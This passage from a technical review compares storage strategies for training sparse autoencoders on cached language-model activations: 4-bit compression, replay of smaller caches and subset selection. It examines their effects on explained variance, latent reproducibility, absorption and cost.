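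If the forward pass already uses bf16, storing its output in bf16 loses no precision. The right baseline for further compression is then a 16-bit cache, not a 32-bit one, so four-bit storage saves a factor of about 4 instead of 8.

### Longer training, fresh text and equal bytes

The main experiments used only 33 million presentations. Yeung repeated some of them with three and ten times as many, and found that SAEs with different seeds became more alike:

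| Presentations | Seed floor | fp16 | int4, standardized | int4, one scale per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 23.0% | 60.6% | 38.0% | 15.6% |
| 98 million | 33.3% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 16.3% |
| 328 million | 42.3% | 50.6% | 46.3% (rotated) | 16.5% |

The good codecs still retain more latents than a new seed does, but their lead shrinks with longer training. At 328 million presentations, the 4-bit cache retained only four percentage points more than a new seed. Among the 774 most stable latents at each training length, however, rotated 4-bit storage retained 88.8% in the shortest runs and 94.2% in the longest, while fp16 stayed at 95.7%, so the smaller lead doesn't mean that compression became more harmful. With one scale per token, longer training didn't help, because the missing information was no longer in the cache.

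The longer runs reused the same 20 million tokens up to 16 times, so different seeds might have become more alike only by fitting the same text. Yeung checked this at 98 million presentations with a cache of 98.5 million distinct tokens, used once. The seed floor was 33.4% with fresh text and 33.3% with replay, while standardized 4-bit storage retained 38.8% with fresh text and 38.7% with replay. The floor therefore rose because of the longer training, not the repetition. Koriagin and colleagues also found that replay does little harm once a cache holds enough distinct activations.

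A smaller format could also be worth using because it makes room for more text. Standardized int4 holds 79 million tokens in the space fp16 needs for 20 million. Yeung trained SAEs on both caches for the same number of presentations and compared them with fp32 SAEs trained on fresh text. The comparison used different seeds so that neither cache benefited from sharing the reference's data order.

| Cache | Distinct tokens | Size | Latents shared with fresh-text fp32 SAEs |
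|---|---|---|---|
| fp32, fresh text | 98.5 million | 303 GB | 33.4% |
| fp32 | 20.0 million | 61.4 GB | 32.8% |
| fp16 | 20.0 million | 30.7 GB | 32.6% |
| int4, standardized | 79.0 million | 30.6 GB | 32.6% |
| int4, one scale per token | 20.0 million | 7.8 GB | 15.9% |

The two caches of equal size performed equally well. Four times the text brought no measurable benefit at this training length, and neither did the extra precision of fp16 or fp32. If neither is needed, the sensible next step is to store only 20 million tokens in standardized int4, which would take 7.8 gigabytes. Yeung didn't include that cache in this comparison, but the earlier results with new seeds suggest it would do about as well.

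### Smaller files barely speed up training

In principle, a 4-bit cache should load eight times as fast as an fp32 one. Yeung measured complete training runs on an A100, reading from a local disk or from a network drive. The program restored the compressed numbers to fp32 on either the CPU or the GPU. The table gives thousands of activations per second:

| Format | Local disk, CPU | Local disk, GPU | Network drive, CPU | Network drive, GPU |
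|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 117.0 | 118.5 | 75.1 | 119.5 |
| fp16 | 114.6 | 121.0 | 115.1 | 119.7 |
| int4, standardized | 92.9 | 129.1 | 50.1 | 123.8 |

The fastest 4-bit run was 1.09 times as fast as the fastest fp32 run when both read from the local disk, and 1.04 times as fast when both read from the network drive. Yeung had decided beforehand that a speedup below 1.10 would not be a material gain.

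Where the decoding happens matters more than the format. Unpacking 4-bit numbers on the CPU kept the loader busy 99% of the time and made training slower than with uncompressed data. When the GPU did the decoding, the loader was busy for only 8% of the run from local disk. Those runs also shuffled the activations on the GPU, so the improvement isn't due only to moving the decoding. The results from the network drive are less certain because its speed varied between 60 and 840 megabytes per second.

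Training on about 120,000 activations per second requires reading 367 megabytes per second from storage in fp32, or 48 in standardized int4. Compression should therefore speed up training only when storage can't deliver the uncompressed data fast enough. This happened in the GPT-2 project that trained from Amazon's S3, where Amazon's standard tools were too slow for the fp32 activations. In 4 bits, the same activations would have needed only 75 megabytes per second, and the author could have used those tools if the T4 could unpack the data quickly enough.

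### Sites and formats that remain untested

Yeung tested only residual stream sites in two small models, with at most 328 million presentations, compared with at least 4 billion for each Gemma Scope SAE. Channel sizes may differ in the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers, so the 4-bit storage results might not hold there. Yeung also did not test fp8, an 8-bit floating-point format, or formats that give each small block of numbers its own scale. A block format might reduce the problem of large channels without standardizing.

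The detailed ranking applies only to TopK SAEs. Yeung also tried JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, which gives each latent its own activation threshold. These SAEs retained about 24% of their latents under a new seed and 25% to 26% with the good codecs. Those results are too close to show whether 16 bits are better than 4. With the simple 4-bit codec, the SAE retained 13.7%, but it also ended up with twice as many active latents per token, so the comparison isn't fair.

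The study has a single author, Yeung, who used Anthropic's Claude to write code, run experiments and draft text. No independent group appears to have repeated it. Others can check the numbers against the released scripts and results, and the criteria for success in several experiments were written down before they ran.

Since the percentages change from site to site, Yeung recommends measuring the reference points again for each new setup. This takes four extra training runs: one on identical data, two with new seeds, and one with a millionth of the values changed. Each candidate codec then needs its own run. For Gemma 2 9B, where training one SAE with 131,072 latents takes about a day on eight TPU v3 chips, the four runs would cost roughly $1,500 at $2 per chip hour. Replacing one site's 115 terabytes of fp32 activations with 4-bit ones would save about $2,000 a month at the cloud price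 of $20 per terabyte.

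## Reusing a smaller cache instead of storing every activation

Replaying cached activations lets a project store fewer of them, rather than shrinking each one as compression does. Koriagin and colleagues tested how small a replayed cache can be before an SAE's explained variance drops. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on less data still learn the same latents.

### What replay can't supply

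If a cache holds $U$ distinct activations and the SAE trains for $N$ presentations, training goes through the cache $N/U$ times. For example, 20 million distinct activations and 1.28 billion presentations give 64 passes. Repeated passes can help the SAE fit the features in the cache, but they can't add features that the cache lacks.

If a feature occurs in a fraction $p$ of activations, and the activations are independent, the chance that a cache misses it entirely is

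$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}$$

A feature that occurs once in ten million activations has $p = 10^{-7}$. A cache of 20 million activations contains it twice on average and has a 13.5% chance of missing it entirely. For a cache of 160 million, the average is 16 and the chance of missing it is about one in nine million. Learning a feature's direction probably takes more than one example, so the chance that the smaller cache has too few is higher than 13.5%.

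Koriagin and colleagues point out that real activations aren't independent. A rare feature may appear ten times in one article and then not again for a hundred million tokens. The chance of missing the feature then depends on how many articles the cache draws from, and it rises to 82% for the smaller cache and 20% for the larger one. Keeping a few activations from each of many texts, as Bricken and colleagues did, makes the cached activations closer to independent.

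The experiments can't show whether replay loses features this rare. Koriagin and colleagues measured explained variance on a million held-out tokens, where such a feature would appear 0.1 times on average. Their results apply to features common enough to affect the reconstruction of ordinary text.

### Ninety-six training runs

The main experiment used the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Koriagin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs, which keep an average of 32 latents active per token but let the number vary. They tried four widths, from about 16,000 to 128,000 latents, and training lengths of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion presentations.

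For each combination they tested eight cache sizes. With the largest, the SAE trained on each activation once. Each smaller cache held half as many activations as the one before, and the SAE went through the smallest 128 times. Every SAE in a series therefore had the same amount of training, and only the number of distinct activations changed.

Very small caches did badly. With 32,000 latents and 128 million presentations, explained variance was 58.7% when the SAE replayed one million activations and 66.1% when every activation was new. As the cache grew, the scores rose quickly and then levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues recommend the smallest tested cache that came within half a percentage point of the best score in its series:

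| Latents | 128 million presentations | 640 million | 1.28 billion | Storage at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million | 20 million | 20 million | 152.6 GiB |
| 32,000 | 16 million | 40 million | 40 million | 305 GiB |
| 64,000 | 16 million | 80 million | 80 million | 610 GiB |
| 128,000 | 16 million | 80 million | 160 million | 1.19 TiB |

Storing a new activation for each of the 1.28 billion presentations would take 9.54 TiB in bf16. The narrowest SAE needed 1/64 of that space, and the widest needed 1/8.

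In the longest runs, the recommended cache holds about 1,250 distinct activations per latent, so it doubles whenever the number of latents doubles. For the three narrower SAEs, doubling training from 640 million to 1.28 billion presentations didn't change the recommended cache size, so a project can train these SAEs for longer without more storage.

The shortest runs left the 128,000-latent SAE undertrained even with fresh activations. Its best score was 67.3%, compared with 72.0% in the longest runs. A small cache could easily match that low score, so the SAE's apparent need for only 16 million activations in the shortest runs is misleading.

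Koriagin and colleagues report each result as a range from the smallest cache that passed to the next size up, such as 20 to 40 million. If the scores rise smoothly, the threshold is below that range. For the narrowest SAE in the longest runs, a cache of 10 million failed and one of 20 million passed, so the threshold is between them.

The recommendation also depends on how much loss a project accepts. At 640 million presentations, accepting a loss of a quarter of a point doubles the recommended cache for three of the four widths, while accepting a full point halves it for three of the four. For comparison, doubling the number of latents in the longest runs raised the best score by 1.7 to 2.8 points, so half a point is a small but real loss.

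Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting once and don't report how much the score varies with the random seed, so a cache that narrowly passed or failed might get the opposite result in a second run.

### Other layers, models and kinds of text

The same levelling off appeared at layers 5 and 25 of Llama, and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These tests used 32,000 latents and 1.28 billion presentations. The best scores ranged from 68.1% at Llama's layer 15 to 79.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model, so a project can't use the score from one model or layer as a target for another.

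In a test with 32,000 latents and 640 million presentations, the recommended cache was 40 million activations for BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The JumpReLU SAE had about 100 active latents per token instead of 32, which is weak evidence that the result doesn't depend on one level of sparsity. Koriagin and colleagues didn't vary the number of active latents systematically, and all the BatchTopK runs in their main experiment used 32.

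The kind of text had some effect. With the same width and training length, these were the explained variances on mathematical web pages and Python code:

| Distinct activations | Mathematics | Python |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 65.2% | 70.8% |
| 40 million | 66.1% | 71.2% |
| 80 million | 66.5% | 71.4% |
| 640 million, no replay | 66.7% | 71.6% |

SAEs trained on Python or ordinary web text needed 40 million activations to come within half a point of the best score, while those trained on mathematics needed 80 million. Koriagin and colleagues tested each SAE on the kind of text it was trained on. They didn't test whether an SAE trained on a small cache of web text also works well on mathematics, as a general-purpose SAE would have to.

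### More data can make absorption worse

Koriagin and colleagues ran 24 of their SAEs through SAEBench, a public collection of tests, because explained variance doesn't measure whether a person can understand the latents. In SAEBench's automated interpretability test, a language model describes a latent from examples and then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. The sparse probing test measures whether a few latents are enough to recognize a given concept.

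Sparse probing scores barely changed across the range of cache sizes. Automated interpretability scores stayed high but came close to their best only with caches two to four times the recommended size (40 million activations for 16,000 latents, and 160 million for 32,000 and 64,000). The differences beyond the recommended size were small.

Absorption behaved differently, becoming worse as the number of distinct activations increased for the SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 latents. Absorption occurs when a specific latent activates in place of a more general one. For example, a latent for animals might stay inactive on the word "dog" because a separate latent for dogs activates instead, so anyone relying on the animal latent would miss dogs.

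Ghosh and colleagues found the same tendency in SAEs that use a simple sparsity penalty (ReLU SAEs). Across matched settings on Gemma 2 2B, absorption was 9.8 percentage points higher with 500 million activations than with 5 million, and 3.0 points higher than with 50 million. For BatchTopK SAEs, the differences were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

Paulo and Belrose note that longer training also increases absorption, but that can't explain the result of Koriagin and colleagues, who kept the number of presentations fixed. Their result shows that a larger cache isn't better by every measure. Absorption may increase because more varied data contains more examples of specific concepts, which makes the SAE more likely to give them their own latents.

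### What a repeated activation is worth

Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula to all 96 results. It first converts replayed data into an equivalent number of fresh activations, using an idea from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a study of language models that train repeatedly on limited text. After $r$ repeats, another presentation is worth $e^{-r/R^*}$ as much as a fresh activation. Adding up this declining value over $R = N/U - 1$ repeats gives the effective count:

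$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. When the number of repeats reaches $R^*$, the repeated activations are worth on average 63% as much as fresh ones. With far more repeats, the effective count approaches a limit of $U(1 + R^*)$.

Explained variance then depends on the effective count and the number of latents $D$:

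$$EV = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,D^{-0.526}$$

The first subtracted term is the loss from a limited number of latents, and the second is the loss from limited data. The constants reproduce the measured values only when $D$ is in thousands of latents and the number of activations is in millions. If both were counted individually, the formula would give about 0.76 for nearly every run.

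For 16,000 latents, 20 million distinct activations and 1.28 billion presentations, the calculation is:

1. The number of repeats is $R = 1{,}280/20 - 1 = 63$.
2. The repetition constant is $R^* = 103.3 \times 16^{-0.526} = 24.0$.
3. The effective count is $20 \times [1 + 24.0 \times (1 - e^{-63/24.0})] = 466$ million.
4. The explained variance is $0.760 - 0.0853 - 0.0235 = 0.651$.

So 64 passes over 20 million activations are equivalent to about 466 million fresh ones, and further passes could never raise this above 500 million. The predicted 65.1% for this run fits the measured range of 64.8% to 65.3%. The formula also works when the cache is far too small: for one million activations and 128 million presentations at the same width, both the prediction and the measurement are 58.0%.

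Wider SAEs benefit less from repetition. By the formula, $R^*$ falls from 24 with 16,000 latents to 8 with 128,000. Letting $R^*$ vary with width fitted the data much better than using one constant, even after a statistical penalty for the extra parameter.

The formula is less reliable for choosing a cache. Its typical error is 0.48 percentage points, about the same as the half-point tolerance. It gave the same cache size as the measurements in six of the twelve combinations and the next larger size in the other six.

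Part of the error comes from subtracting the two losses separately, which makes the predicted benefit of more fresh data the same for every width. The measurements show a very different pattern when training grows from 640 million to 1.28 billion presentations:

| Latents | Predicted gain with fresh data | Gain in the best measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.57 points | 0.08 points |
| 32,000 | 0.57 points | 0.07 points |
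| 64,000 | 0.57 points | 0.35 points |
| 128,000 | 0.57 points | 0.87 points |

The narrow SAEs had almost stopped improving, while the widest was still improving. The formula therefore overestimates the value of fresh data for narrow SAEs and tends to give a larger storage size than necessary. For the widest SAE, it underestimates that value and tends to give a size that is too small.

This matters for any project on the scale of Gemma Scope. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gemma Scope used 4 billion tokens for its SAEs with about 16,000 latents and up to 16 billion for the widest. Extending the formula to 4 billion presentations would give a cache of about 65 million activations, a sixtieth of the full set. The flat measurements suggest that 20 million might still be enough. Neither figure has been tested at that length, since the longest training run in the study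 was 1.28 billion presentations. A short series of trial runs at the project's own site would be a better guide than these constants.

### Replay also saves forward passes

Suppose again that generating an activation takes five times as much computation as training the SAE on it. Training on 1.28 billion fresh activations then takes 1,280 × (5 + 1) = 7,680 units. Generating only 20 million activations and reusing them for the same amount of training takes 20 × 5 + 1,280 = 1,380 units. This reduces the total by a factor of about 5.6, close to the limit of 6, since training the SAE still takes 1,280 units.

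Wider SAEs save less, partly because they need larger caches. The next table combines the recommended caches at 1.28 billion presentations with the earlier FLOP estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model read at mid-depth:

| Latents | Generation compared with SAE training | Reduction in storage | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 9.9 times | 64 times | 9.5 times |
| 32,000 | 5.0 times | 32 times | 5.2 times |
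| 64,000 | 2.5 times | 16 times | 3.0 times |
| 128,000 | 1.2 times | 8 times | 1.9 times |

These are estimates of arithmetic, not running time, and an SAE reading from a slow disk might not speed up this much.

A replayed cache saves forward passes starting with the first SAE, unlike a cache of fresh activations, because $U$ is smaller than $N$ in the break-even condition. At the accelerator speed and price assumed for Gemma Scope, generating 1.28 billion activations would cost about $21, and generating 20 million would cost 33 cents. At $20 per terabyte per month, cloud storage would cost $210 a month for the full set and about $3.30 for the small one. Keeping the full cache for a month would therefore cost ten times as much as regenerating it, while the small cache would save money even if it were used to train only one SAE.

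The smaller cache also makes shuffling easier. At 152.6 GiB, it fits in the main memory of a large server, which can reshuffle the activations before every pass. The project then needs neither Anthropic's multi-pass shuffle nor a fast disk. Standardized int4 would reduce the same cache to about 41 gigabytes. Yeung's longer runs successfully combined replay with 4-bit storage on GPT-2 small, but no one appears to have tested the combination on Llama.

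### Choosing which activations to keep

If a project stores only a small share of its activations, it could try choosing the most useful ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. They trained four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M, with widths of 16,384 and 65,536 latents (only the larger width for Qwen). They kept 1%, 5% or 10% of each fresh pool of activations, for totals of 5, 25 and 50 million. The comparison SAEs were trained on 500 million.

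Farthest-point sampling skews the data toward unusually long vectors, since these tend to be far from everything else. For Gemma, the average length of the selected activations was 29% above normal when the method kept 5 million and 19% above when it kept 50 million. Random selection left the average unchanged.

As a result, SAEs trained on the farthest-point subsets were worse at reconstructing ordinary activations. Ghosh and colleagues measured this with the loss recovered, which compares the language model's predictions before and after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. A score of 100% means that the predictions are equally good, while 0% means that they are as bad as when the activations are set to zero. This table shows the results for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents and a target of 80 active ones:

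| Activations | Loss recovered, random | Loss recovered, farthest-point | Active latents, random | Active latents, farthest-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 97.9% | 95.1% | 80 | 51 |
| 25 million | 98.5% | 97.4% | 81 | 55 |
| 50 million | 98.5% | 97.9% | 80 | 58 |
| 500 million (all) | 98.7% | – | 80 | – |

SAEs trained with farthest-point sampling scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of the matched comparisons, but they also had fewer active latents, as the last two columns show. Sparser SAEs often score higher on this test. For example, among the Gemma BatchTopK SAEs of this width trained on all 500 million activations, the one with 80 active latents scored 82.1% and the one with 160 scored 80.0%. Some of the advantage may therefore come from sparsity, and a fair test would compare SAEs with equal numbers of active latents.

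Both methods reduce storage, but neither reduces the number of forward passes. Keeping a random 1% of each pool does draw on more text. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, 5 million activations chosen at random from 500 million could come from about 490,000 contexts, while 5 million consecutive ones would come from fewer than 5,000. For a project with little disk space and plenty of computing power, random thinning is a practical way to make a small cache more varied. If forward passes are the main constraint, it is better to keep more activations from each text.

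### Similar scores, different latents

With random selection, 25 million activations gave nearly the same loss recovered as 500 million. Ghosh and colleagues then checked whether the SAEs had learned the same latents. They matched the latents of each SAE trained on less data one to one with those of the SAE trained on 500 million activations, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and the pair's cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder weights, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

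| Model and type of SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

More latents have a partner when the similarity threshold is lower. For Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK and 50 million activations, 72.8% of latents had a partner with a similarity of at least 0.3, and 49.5% had one with a similarity of at least 0.5. But latents paired at these levels can respond to different things. In one Gemma pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical terms, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both responded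 to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, training on a random fraction of it should give the same latents as training on all of it. The proof assumes that there is only one best dictionary and that training finds it. Paulo and Belrose found differences between seeds, which suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails in practice.

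The low percentages can't be attributed entirely to a lack of distinct activations. The paper states that each selected activation is used once and that all runs have the same number of optimization steps. These can't both be true at the stated batch size of 2,048, because 5 million activations fill 2,441 batches and 500 million fill 244,141. If the smaller runs were shorter, their SAEs had less training as well as less data.

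The ReLU results suggest that the small runs either took more than 2,441 steps or used a shortened sparsity schedule. The sparsity penalty takes 5,000 steps to reach full strength on the original schedule, so a run of 2,441 steps would end with about half the intended penalty, which should leave more latents active. But the 16,384-latent SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million Gemma activations had 83 and 84 active latents in the sparsest setting.

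The study also lacks a baseline for how many latents would still match after a trivial change to the data. The SAEs probably started from the same random weights, because in two of the three published example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs. But in Yeung's tests with the same seed, even a tiny change to the cache could leave about 30% of the latents without a match. Part of the difference between 28.9% and 100% may therefore be unrelated to the amount of data. The steady rise from 5 to 50 million is better evidence that more data, more training or both bring the latents closer to those of the reference.

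These results are consistent with those of Koriagin and colleagues, since both studies found that reconstruction needs far fewer distinct activations than projects usually use. Koriagin and colleagues never matched latents between SAEs, so their results don't show whether a replayed cache produces the same latents as fresh data. They do support replay when the goal is one SAE with good reconstruction and understandable latents.

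*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the replay study, suggests how different latents can produce nearly equal scores. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in seed, then separated the stable latents, which reappeared in nearly every SAE, from the unstable ones, which reappeared in almost none. Removing unstable latents barely reduced explained variance, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, although each SAE divided that region differently. If the same happens when the amount of data changes, a small cache could reproduce the latents that matter most for reconstruction while changing many of the others.

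Yeung's comparison on GPT-2 small comes closest to testing whether replay itself changes the latents. SAEs with different seeds were about as similar after replay as after training on fresh text. To answer this for larger models, someone would have to train two SAEs on Llama from the same starting weights for the same number of steps, one on fresh activations and the other on a replayed cache, and match their latents. A third SAE, trained on fresh activations from different text, would show how much of the difference comes from replay rather than from a change of data.
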